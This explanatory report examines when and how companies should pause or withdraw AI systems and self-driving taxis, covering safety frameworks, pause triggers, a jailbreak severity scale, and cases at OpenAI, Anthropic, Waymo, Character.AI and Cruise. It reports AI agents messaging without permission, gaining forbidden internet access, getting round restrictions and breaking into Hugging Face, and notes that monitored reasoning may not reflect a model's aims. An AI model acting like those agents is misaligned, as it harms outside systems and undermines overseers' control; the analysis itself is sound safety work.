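Critics thought OpenAI should have acted earlier. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several of them believed the models behind the break-in were already Critical. One critic, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because the flaws those models exploited might not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions on this point. A company that both writes and interprets its own threshold can usually find ambiguity of this kind.

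Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes the delay as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that laboratories and countries needed tools for coordinating their pace, according to Fortune (2026). Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public.

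When OpenAI withheld its next model in late September, academics welcomed the decision but disliked how much depended on the company. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

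### How far companies bind themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the promise. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with a published safety framework.

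The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is firmer. Under Measure 4.2, a company that has signed the code goes ahead with a model only if it has judged the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, which can mean adding safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model. The company still defines "acceptable" itself, but it must justify its definition. OpenAI covers its European duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and may define catastrophic risk differently in its voluntary framework. A change to the voluntary framework therefore doesn't necessarily loosen the European one.

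Developers usually allow exceptions to their safety requirements because of competition. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which has a serious weakness: the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone else. The public announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders can check it.

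Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause in a footnote, but the main text required the company to replace a model with a weaker one if it could not protect the model adequately, even with temporary measures. Anthropic also had to pause training comparable models until its security against theft was good enough. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, from what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could greatly speed up AI research if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are weaker.

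Anthropic mainly argues that the total danger depends on every developer. It says that if it stopped and others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that governments have been slow to act and that no company can meet the strictest standards alone. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. OpenAI did slow down alone in August and still released Astra in September. This only partly rebuts their claim, because a delay of a few weeks sets a company back much less than an open-ended pause.

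Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. Even so, they came to view the new policy more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have had serious consequences for the company.

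The timing of one revision still looks bad. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher, a threshold that would have obliged it to explain in writing how it had reduced the resulting risks. It judged that its newest model, Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

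Later revisions have restored some caution. In April, Anthropic stated explicitly that it remained free to pause, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to show the full reports to at least 200 employees and says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken the statement about pausing, because it describes an attitude.

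These texts have been a poor guide to what the companies did. Six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, though no rule required it to. OpenAI had a rule that called for a halt but carried out only a partial one. Still, a written rule gives critics something to hold a company to, as Nolan's experts did in July. The rule would be more useful if the company could not change it while deciding whether to release a model. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on the day the company gave its staff access to Mythos Preview, which may be a coincidence. A company could remove the doubt by promising to apply new release criteria to a model it has already begun to test only if they are stricter.

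## Deciding when to pause a system in use

A company that releases a system relies on a forecast based on tests and on guesses about how customers and attackers will behave. It starts to learn how accurate the forecast was once people use the system. When it learns something worrying, it usually has to decide whether to pause the system without yet knowing how serious the problem is.

### The signals

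| Signal | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reports | Somebody has already been hurt | Victims who don't use the system may not know where to complain |
| Near misses | They are more common than injuries, so they appear sooner | Managers may treat them as proof that the system copes |
| A rising error rate | It can reveal a gradual decline before anyone complains | Error counts also go up and down by chance |
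| A published exploit | Anyone can now copy the attack | The exploit may be minor, or may not work |
| Observed abuse | Someone is already misusing the system | The provider sees only what its monitoring catches |

A fault that returns after a repair deserves more weight than a new one, because it suggests the provider has misunderstood the cause. Waymo updated its driverless taxis in late 2025 to stop them passing school buses that had their red lights flashing. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began investigating whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

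### Turning a signal into a trigger

No one is obliged to act on a signal until someone specifies what will trigger action. For an error rate, the trigger is a threshold, and setting it lower catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms.

A tool that sorts emergency calls might normally send four a day to the wrong place. If the errors are independent, chance will produce nine or more on about eight days a year, and eleven or more on about one day a year. If a fault doubled the average to eight, a trigger set at nine errors a day would catch it after about two and a half days on average, while a trigger set at eleven would take nearly five and a half. The lower trigger would catch such a fault about three days sooner and prevent about 12 misdirected calls each time, but it would also cause about seven more false alarms a year.

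The operator can use both numbers by requiring someone to investigate the same day at nine errors, and to stop the tool at eleven unless they can explain the rise. Most false alarms then lead only to a few hours of investigation, during which the tool keeps running.

A trigger for pausing the system also needs a named person who must act, a deputy for nights and holidays, a deadline, and a default action in case nobody answers. Without a default, the system keeps running whenever people are busy or unsure. Fixed triggers cover only the problems that somebody anticipated, so at least one person should have the authority to pause the system when no trigger has been met.

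### How close misuse is

For deliberate misuse, the evidence gets stronger in four steps:

1. The system has a dangerous capability.
2. Someone finds a bypass, a way past the safeguards.
3. The bypass becomes public.
4. Someone uses it to do harm.

A dangerous capability is a reason to build safeguards or limit the release, but rarely to pause a product whose safeguards are working. However, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August because it could not rule out a critical hacking ability.

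When someone finds a way around a system's safeguards, the provider's response depends largely on who knows about it. If a tester reports it privately, the provider may have time to fix the flaw while the system keeps running. If it has been published, the provider should assume that attackers know about it too, and needs to fix it quickly, narrow the service or pause the system. Once harm has begun, the provider has to estimate how much more will follow.

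Abuse can begin before a provider learns of any bypass. Grok's users could digitally undress people in photos without one, so the abuse reached an enormous scale within days. Criminals who find a bypass have good reason to keep it secret, so a provider may see the abuse before it learns the method. A week without reports of abuse is reassuring only if the provider's monitoring would probably have caught any abuse that occurred.

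How long a provider can wait also depends on how much harm a single user could do. If a bypass gives real help with a biological weapon, the provider should suspend access to that function at the second step unless it can block the bypass at once.

### A rule for pausing

A full pause is seldom the only option. The provider might switch off one function, restrict the system to certain users, return to an earlier version or have a person check each result. A deployer can do some of this too. A sensible rule is to pause fully if the system would still do more harm than good under the best narrower measure.

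Consider an invented tool that suggests drug doses in a hospital. After an odd result, the staff think there is a 30% chance that the tool has a flaw. If it does, it causes 10 serious errors a day. The expected harm is

0.30 × 10 = 3 serious errors a day.

The hospital could have a pharmacist check every unusual dose, which would stop 70% of these errors. That would leave

3 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.9 serious errors a day.

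The tool also prevents errors that doctors would make without it, and the decision depends on how many. The table below gives the expected change in serious errors per day compared with working without the tool. A negative number means patients are better off with it.

| Choice | If the tool prevents 0.5 errors a day | If the tool prevents 2 errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it unchanged | +2.5 | +1.0 |
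| Keep it, with the pharmacist's check | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Pause it | 0 | 0 |

The hospital should pause the tool if it prevents only 0.5 errors a day, but keep it and add the check if it prevents 2. If no pharmacist is available to do the check, the hospital should pause the tool even if it prevents 2 errors a day, because without the check it would cause one more error a day than it prevents.

The 30% is the least reliable number because it was estimated in a hurry, but the hospital only needs to know whether the chance of a flaw is high enough to make a pause worthwhile. With the pharmacist's check in place, that means above 17% for the less useful tool and above 67% for the more useful one. Two doctors who put the chance at 20% and 50% would therefore both pause the less useful tool and keep using the more useful one.

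The narrower measure may also remove some of the benefit. If the hospital had switched the tool off for all children, the tool would no longer have prevented errors in their care. The right comparison is then between the harm and the benefit that remain after the narrower measure.

The benefit also depends on what people would do without the tool. Staff who have relied on it for two years may have become slower or less accurate at working out doses themselves. A trial from before the hospital adopted the tool could then understate the harm from a pause.

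### Acting early

A provider has good reason to act before the evidence is complete, because it can end a pause but can't undo a death. If the hospital pauses the less useful tool for two days and finds no flaw, it loses the chance to prevent one serious error. If it keeps the tool running with the pharmacist's check and the flaw is real, patients suffer six serious errors in the same two days. If it waits for proof before doing anything, patients could suffer ten a day.

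A pause can be reversed, but its effects may be permanent. A patient may die from a wrong dose that the paused tool would have caught. Irreversibility favours a pause when running the system does more lasting damage than stopping it. This was clearly true of Grok's image editing, where people would have lost some entertainment and convenience during a pause. The hospital has to compare the severity of the errors its tool causes with that of the errors it prevents. Suppose the flaw causes fatal overdoses, while the errors that the tool prevents mostly mean a longer stay. If the hospital counts each overdose as three of the other errors, the remaining harm rises from 0.9 to 2.7, and it should pause even the more useful tool.

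False alarms also do other harm. Staff who have repeatedly stopped a tool for nothing will be slower to stop it again, and managers may quietly raise the threshold for a pause. Users may switch to something worse while they wait. The remedy is to keep each pause small and short by stopping only the function in doubt and setting a deadline for someone to review the decision.

### A scale for jailbreaks

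Applying the rule requires an estimate of harm, which is hard to make for a newly reported jailbreak. People use the word "jailbreak" both for getting a model to explain an old computer virus and for getting it to break into banks, which is much more worrying. After Claude Fable 5 returned from the suspension that the American government ordered in June 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It is meant to give companies and governments a common language for jailbreaks that help with hacking.

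The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get a provisional level.

| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
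| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One technique that works on many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | The technique is public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain matters most. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated level 0, however broad or public it is. Poor output also lowers the capability gain score. For example, if a jailbroken model produces 50 supposed attacks and only an expert could pick out the two that work, the attacker still needs that expertise.

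Assessors may raise the provisional level, for instance if there is no quick repair or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it. This helps protect against a provider understating a bad result.

The scale also helps with the second and third steps towards misuse. A technique that a trusted person keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, and gets the full score once it is public. But no axis covers the fourth step, whether anyone is using the jailbreak. To base a trigger on the scale, a company would have to add a measure of use and decide what to do at each level. For example, it might restrict the affected function at level 3 and pause it at level 4, or at any level once it sees serious abuse.

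Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that many programs use to log their activity. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw in December 2021, and no other tool could find it then, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that got a model to find the same flaw today would be at level 0, because the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it.

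Pausing a model today because it can find Log4Shell, a flaw that free tools also find, would protect nobody and inconvenience people trying to repair their systems.

The comparison works less well when the other tools are competing AI models. Suppose three companies each have a model that people can jailbreak to write the same dangerous attack. Each company can point to the other two models and correctly conclude that its own adds nothing. All three jailbreaks are then at level 0 and all three models keep running, although attackers would lose the ability if all three companies repaired their models.

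The same reasoning favors developers that follow a rival in releasing a model with a dangerous ability. A jailbreak of the first such model gets a high score, but the score falls once rivals release models with the same weakness, even though attackers then have more ways to get what they want.

Anthropic could fairly reply that one company often can't change what others offer. If a capable model is free to download, pausing a commercial service won't stop attackers from using that model. This suggests scoring each jailbreak twice. The first score would compare it with everything attackers can use now, to help a single company decide what to do. The second would compare it only with tools that no provider can still repair or switch off. A jailbreak at level 0 on the first score and level 3 on the second would be a problem for the companies to fix together, or for a government to make them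 fix.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models were running inside the company with some safeguards off, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI failed to pause a test, but the decisions were of the same kind as those about pausing a product. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

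| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an AI agent exchanging messages with other agents without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the messages or grasp their importance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test | The staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
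| 5 July | After a breakdown, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | They restarted the hacking tests |
| 19 July | Another alert revealed suspicious activity | They investigated and began stopping the tests |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, one day after the restart, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own models four days later.

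The decision of 27 June is the easiest to criticise. The agents were misusing a system that OpenAI had given them only for installing software, and stopping the test would have disrupted little because no customer depended on it. As an invented example, if a day's delay cost $100,000 and a break-in would do $20 million of damage, stopping would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeded 0.5%. The decision is still fairly easy to understand, since people who run a hacking test expect to see some hacking.

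On 5 July OpenAI did stop, but it restarted two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing. It had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found others. The May observation might have changed the decision to restart, because it showed that agents had been getting round their restrictions for weeks. A company needs to collect such reports in one place, or each team will see its own piece of the evidence as a minor oddity.

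OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should" have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, so other companies have reason to study these dates too.

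### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause the work if monitoring reports a probable breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. In June, they let the test run because they saw no need to stop it.

The monitoring first has to detect worrying activity. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detection, so about an hour may pass before a pause. The monitoring covers all tests and all trial-and-error training in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. The most serious alerts reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. It eventually wants severe problems to shut down a run without any human decision. It also plans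 to specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which was unclear in July.

Whether the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June depends on what counts as a false alert. The activity was real, so the alert was not false in the ordinary sense. But staff had found an explanation for the activity, and someone under pressure might treat an explained alert as a false one. OpenAI should state that an alert is false only if the activity didn't happen or was within the agents' permissions. The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts, so if the system had graded this one lower, staff would have been as free to continue as they were in June.

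OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is an easy test. The company improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different.

The monitors also rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that research by Anthropic and others has shown that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. The monitors also check the models' actions and internal activity, which gives some protection against misleading reasoning.

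Stopping by default suits internal tests, where a false alarm mostly delays research, but it would be too crude for many released products. If a hospital relied on a chatbot to prioritise patients, an automatic shutdown triggered by a false alert could hurt people. The default there might be to switch off the function in doubt or have a nurse check each answer, with a full pause only if the remaining harm was too great.

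### Waymo's freeway pause

In 2026, Waymo's taxis kept driving into closed freeway lanes and construction zones. The company paused only freeway driving and kept the taxis running on city streets.

In April, six Waymo cars drove past signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, a standing group that reviews such events, began meeting on 20 April, the day after five of the six cases. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars and staff dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes new software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

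Waymo responded much more quickly than OpenAI. It treated near misses as a reason to act, and a named committee could impose restrictions within a day.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway.

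On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those in Arizona, Texas and Florida (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel.

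*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". It is hard to describe eleven incidents in 40 days that way, especially after a repair that was supposed to prevent them. The DMV gave weight to the failed repair. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May.

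Waymo says that none of the eleven incidents involved a collision or an injury, but this is weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, eleven cases without a collision are compatible with a chance of collision as high as 24% each time a car enters a closed lane. This calculation assumes the cases are independent, which is doubtful when three cars enter the same zone. The people at risk are often workers on foot beside fast traffic, so one collision could easily kill someone.

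Suspending freeway rides sacrifices less benefit than Waymo's safety record might suggest. The company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers excludes freeways, so it is of little use for estimating what the public loses when the cars leave them. The clearer losses are convenience and revenue. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, said that freeways matter to Waymo mainly because it needs to reach airports. He also welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before.

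Banning all of Waymo's driving would have been much harder to justify. The 82% figure does apply to city streets, so removing the taxis there would probably have caused more injuries if people had driven themselves instead. Pausing only the freeway service removed the danger of closed freeway lanes and kept most of the known safety benefit.

On 19 November Waymo also filed a recall over a different fault, in how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. This one had involved a collision, but Waymo did not pause its city service. The company had finished updating the software on 6 November, so a pause after that would have prevented little. But it still had no finished remedy for the problem with closed freeway lanes at the end of the month.

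The weak point in Waymo's response was its delay in the autumn. The company restricted freeway driving within a day of the incidents in May, but in November it acted only after the regulator did. A rule to pause freeway driving whenever three cars entered closed freeway lanes within a month would have taken the cars off the freeways by 5 November at the latest, before the encounter with the police and the three incidents on 9 November.

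## Carrying out a pause or withdrawal, and returning to service

Waymo could take its driverless taxis off the freeways in five areas at once because it runs every car itself. Many AI systems are harder to stop because other companies build products on them, cloud firms resell them, and some people have come to rely on them for companionship.

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe how the developer of an advanced model could restrict it or shut it down after release. They borrowed much of the method from cybersecurity and found very little public work on the subject at the time. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists such corrections among the field's unsolved problems.

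### Five ways to restrict a system

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of correction, which a provider can combine.

| Correction | What it stops | What it leaves open | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Known abusers, or access by a group at particular risk | New accounts, stolen accounts and false ages | Character.AI and users under 18 |
| Limiting frequency | Misuse that needs many requests | Harm that takes a single request | Character.AI's two-hour daily limit |
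| Removing functions | One dangerous ability | Other routes to the same result | Meta and the option to name Instagram accounts |
| Barring uses | Use where a failure would cost most | Anyone, or any model, that gets round the ban | Anthropic and live internet access in its tests |
| Shutting the model down | Everything the provider runs | Copies elsewhere, and harm to people who relied on the model | Anthropic and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 |

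Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, used the first three together. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, the company first limited these users to two hours a day, and the ban began on 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the change affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users.

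Stricter filters alone might not have been enough. The company's press release mentioned questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the harm comes from a teenager's attachment to a character rather than from obscene or violent replies, a filter won't prevent it. The ban, however, works only on users whom the company recognises as minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes doubts about how the company would check ages.

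The four-week transition was a compromise, because cutting off a lonely teenager overnight could do harm, but so could four more weeks of a product that the company had decided was wrong for teenagers. The daily limit reduced the risk from continued use but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic imposed a much narrower restriction in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. O'Brien and colleagues classify limits on a model's tools as a way of barring certain uses. The tests could continue, and a model that misbehaved in one was less likely to affect outsiders. But such a limit works only if the model can't get round it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so without permission to use the internet.

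### The procedure

A company has to prepare for a withdrawal in advance, because some failures leave no time to plan. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies write a plan, give it one clear owner, and have staff rehearse it.

If harm is continuing, staff should cut off access first, then copy the logs before repairing or restarting anything, because either can destroy evidence of what went wrong. The logs should include the requests, the answers, and the model's version and settings. Someone also has to review the evidence promptly. After the Cruise crash described below, the full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the company's system notified nobody until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

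The next step is to switch to a fallback, which might be an earlier model, ordinary software or people. The fallback can be much worse than the model and still prevent most of the harm a pause would cause. Suppose a clinic's chatbot sorts 600 patient messages a day, 2% of them urgent, and nurses can sort only 400 by hand. After a three-day pause, 600 messages are unread, about 12 of them urgent. If a crude keyword search finds three quarters of the urgent messages and puts them first for the nurses to read, only about three urgent messages remain unread. The clinic should test this by switching the chatbot off for an afternoon while nothing is wrong, since an untried fallback may not work.

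The provider then has to warn deployers. O'Brien and colleagues would start with those whose failure could endanger people, such as the makers of mental health services, then warn other businesses, and then individual subscribers. To do this, the provider needs a list of who uses the model and for what, which would be very hard to compile in an emergency.

Cloud companies that resell the model need the same warning, with clear instructions for their own customers. In February 2026, shortly after OpenAI retired several models from ChatGPT, Patel asked on a Microsoft forum whether a retirement also applied to Microsoft's cloud (*Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, 2026). Patel needed to know before a live product went down, and got an answer two days later. Two days was tolerable for a planned retirement but would be far too slow in an emergency.

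Older versions may have the same flaw. Going back to an earlier version worked when the April 2025 GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, because the update had caused the problem. It would not stop a jailbreak that works on both versions. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users. The company shuts the model down and checks whether any earlier model could do the same before bringing it back.

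Customers find out about a withdrawal when their product stops working, but other people affected by the system may never hear of it. A hospital that withdraws a flawed dosing tool should use the logs to find every patient whose dose the tool suggested while the flaw was present, have a doctor review those doses, and contact anyone who may have received a wrong one. In Grok's case, the people to notify would have included women and children who had never used it.

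Finally, somebody who did not carry out the shutdown should confirm that the system is off by trying to use it through the website, the app, the API and each cloud reseller. They should also check for agents that were already running when access ended. Journalists did much of this checking for X in January 2026 and found several access routes still open.

### GPT-4o and the people who relied on it

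OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas off the old model, and had preferred its warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. So some customers missed a milder form of the trait that had forced the April rollback.

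OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o went better. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it kept to that date. By then it had given its newer models more personality and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. That figure may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If the total includes free users, most of the people counted could not have chosen GPT-4o.

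OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o remained available through the API, so other companies could still offer it in their own products. This was reasonable for retiring an old product, but it would have left a serious gap if OpenAI had been withdrawing the model because it was dangerous.

OpenAI was able to wait six months between its two attempts. A company withdrawing a dangerous model may have only hours, and its users will be just as attached. It can still explain why it withdrew the model, let people save their conversations and direct anyone in distress to human help. If it expects people to become attached to a model, it should prepare these measures before launch.

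A business may have written and tested hundreds of instructions for one model, and a replacement may respond to them differently. Even a partial restriction can break a product. If a provider reduces how much text a model can accept at once, for example, every request above the new limit fails. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations use some older models for a limited period while they adapt. In a safety withdrawal, the same arrangement would keep the flawed model running, so customers would need a different model or another way of working.

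### Why companies hesitate

O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to set the threshold for withdrawing a model too high, or to neglect the tools for doing so. A withdrawal that breaks customers' products damages the provider's reputation. The provider also loses revenue during the outage, and customers who switch to a competitor may not return. It faces legal risk too if it has promised a minimum level of service and its contracts don't clearly allow it to suspend the model.

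Competition makes each of these drawbacks worse, because a cautious company bears them while losing customers to less careful rivals. It may also doubt that a withdrawal will achieve much if a free model with the same dangerous ability is likely to appear within months.

Early withdrawals were comparatively easy. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Few businesses could have come to depend on either so quickly. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products relied on them. The GPT-4o case gives this some support, since OpenAI reversed a planned removal within a day because paying customers complained. A company withdrawing a model for safety reasons would face the same complaints.

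Better contracts are probably the cheapest remedy. A provider can reserve the right to restrict a model in an emergency, exclude such emergencies from its service guarantees, and agree on refunds in advance. It can also require customers in risky fields to maintain a fallback. But these terms protect the provider more than the public, because a customer may sign and never build the fallback.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that AI companies could pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. If one company had to withdraw a model, the others would cover part of the cost. This would make it easier to withdraw a model early, but members might also test less carefully if they knew competitors would share the cost. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a pool would need rules against free riding. It could, for instance, refuse to pay a member that had skipped agreed tests.

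### Published weights

These measures work poorly for a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a closed model.

A developer can stop distributing the model's files, warn people who have them and publish a repaired version. Careful users will probably switch to it, but the developer most needs to stop those who downloaded the model to misuse it, and they have no reason to switch.

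Cloud providers could shut down some dangerous AI services, even when the operator had copied the model legally. Running a large model for many people takes a lot of computing power, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale services rent it from cloud providers. The providers would first have to find the service, which is hard if the operator has altered or renamed the model. They can do nothing about someone who runs the model on their own machines, and a person seeking help with one attack does not need a large-scale service.

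Researchers are also trying to build models that resist harmful modification, so that safeguards would still work after publication. Reuel and colleagues list this as an open problem too. For now, developers have to assume that they can never fully recall a model they have published.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, handled a serious crash so badly that it lost its permit. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The taxi then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

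The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the next day almost hour by hour in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the woman under it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed state and federal regulators later that morning.

At those briefings, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They planned to play the full video and wait for questions, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video and nobody asked any. The company also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash, and it kept telling reporters well into the afternoon of 3 October that the car had stopped immediately. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another agency.

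Early that afternoon, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected people underneath or very close to them. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That was a reasonable argument against grounding the fleet indefinitely, but the engineers had identified a particular fault that could recur whenever someone ended up under a car. The company could have kept its service running and set every car that hit a person to stay still until a human had checked underneath. O'Brien and colleagues mention that any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. A taxi company may not want to give every engineer the power to stop its fleet, but it could give that power to the safety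 team.

The response also lacked a leader. More than 200 employees passed through an online "war room", and the lawyers concluded that there was "no captain of the ship". Cruise had a plan for such incidents, but at least one employee said staff had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". Senior managers disbanded the crisis team within 24 hours.

Cruise's taxis kept driving in California for three weeks, until the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reports. Much of the senior leadership left in December, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff.

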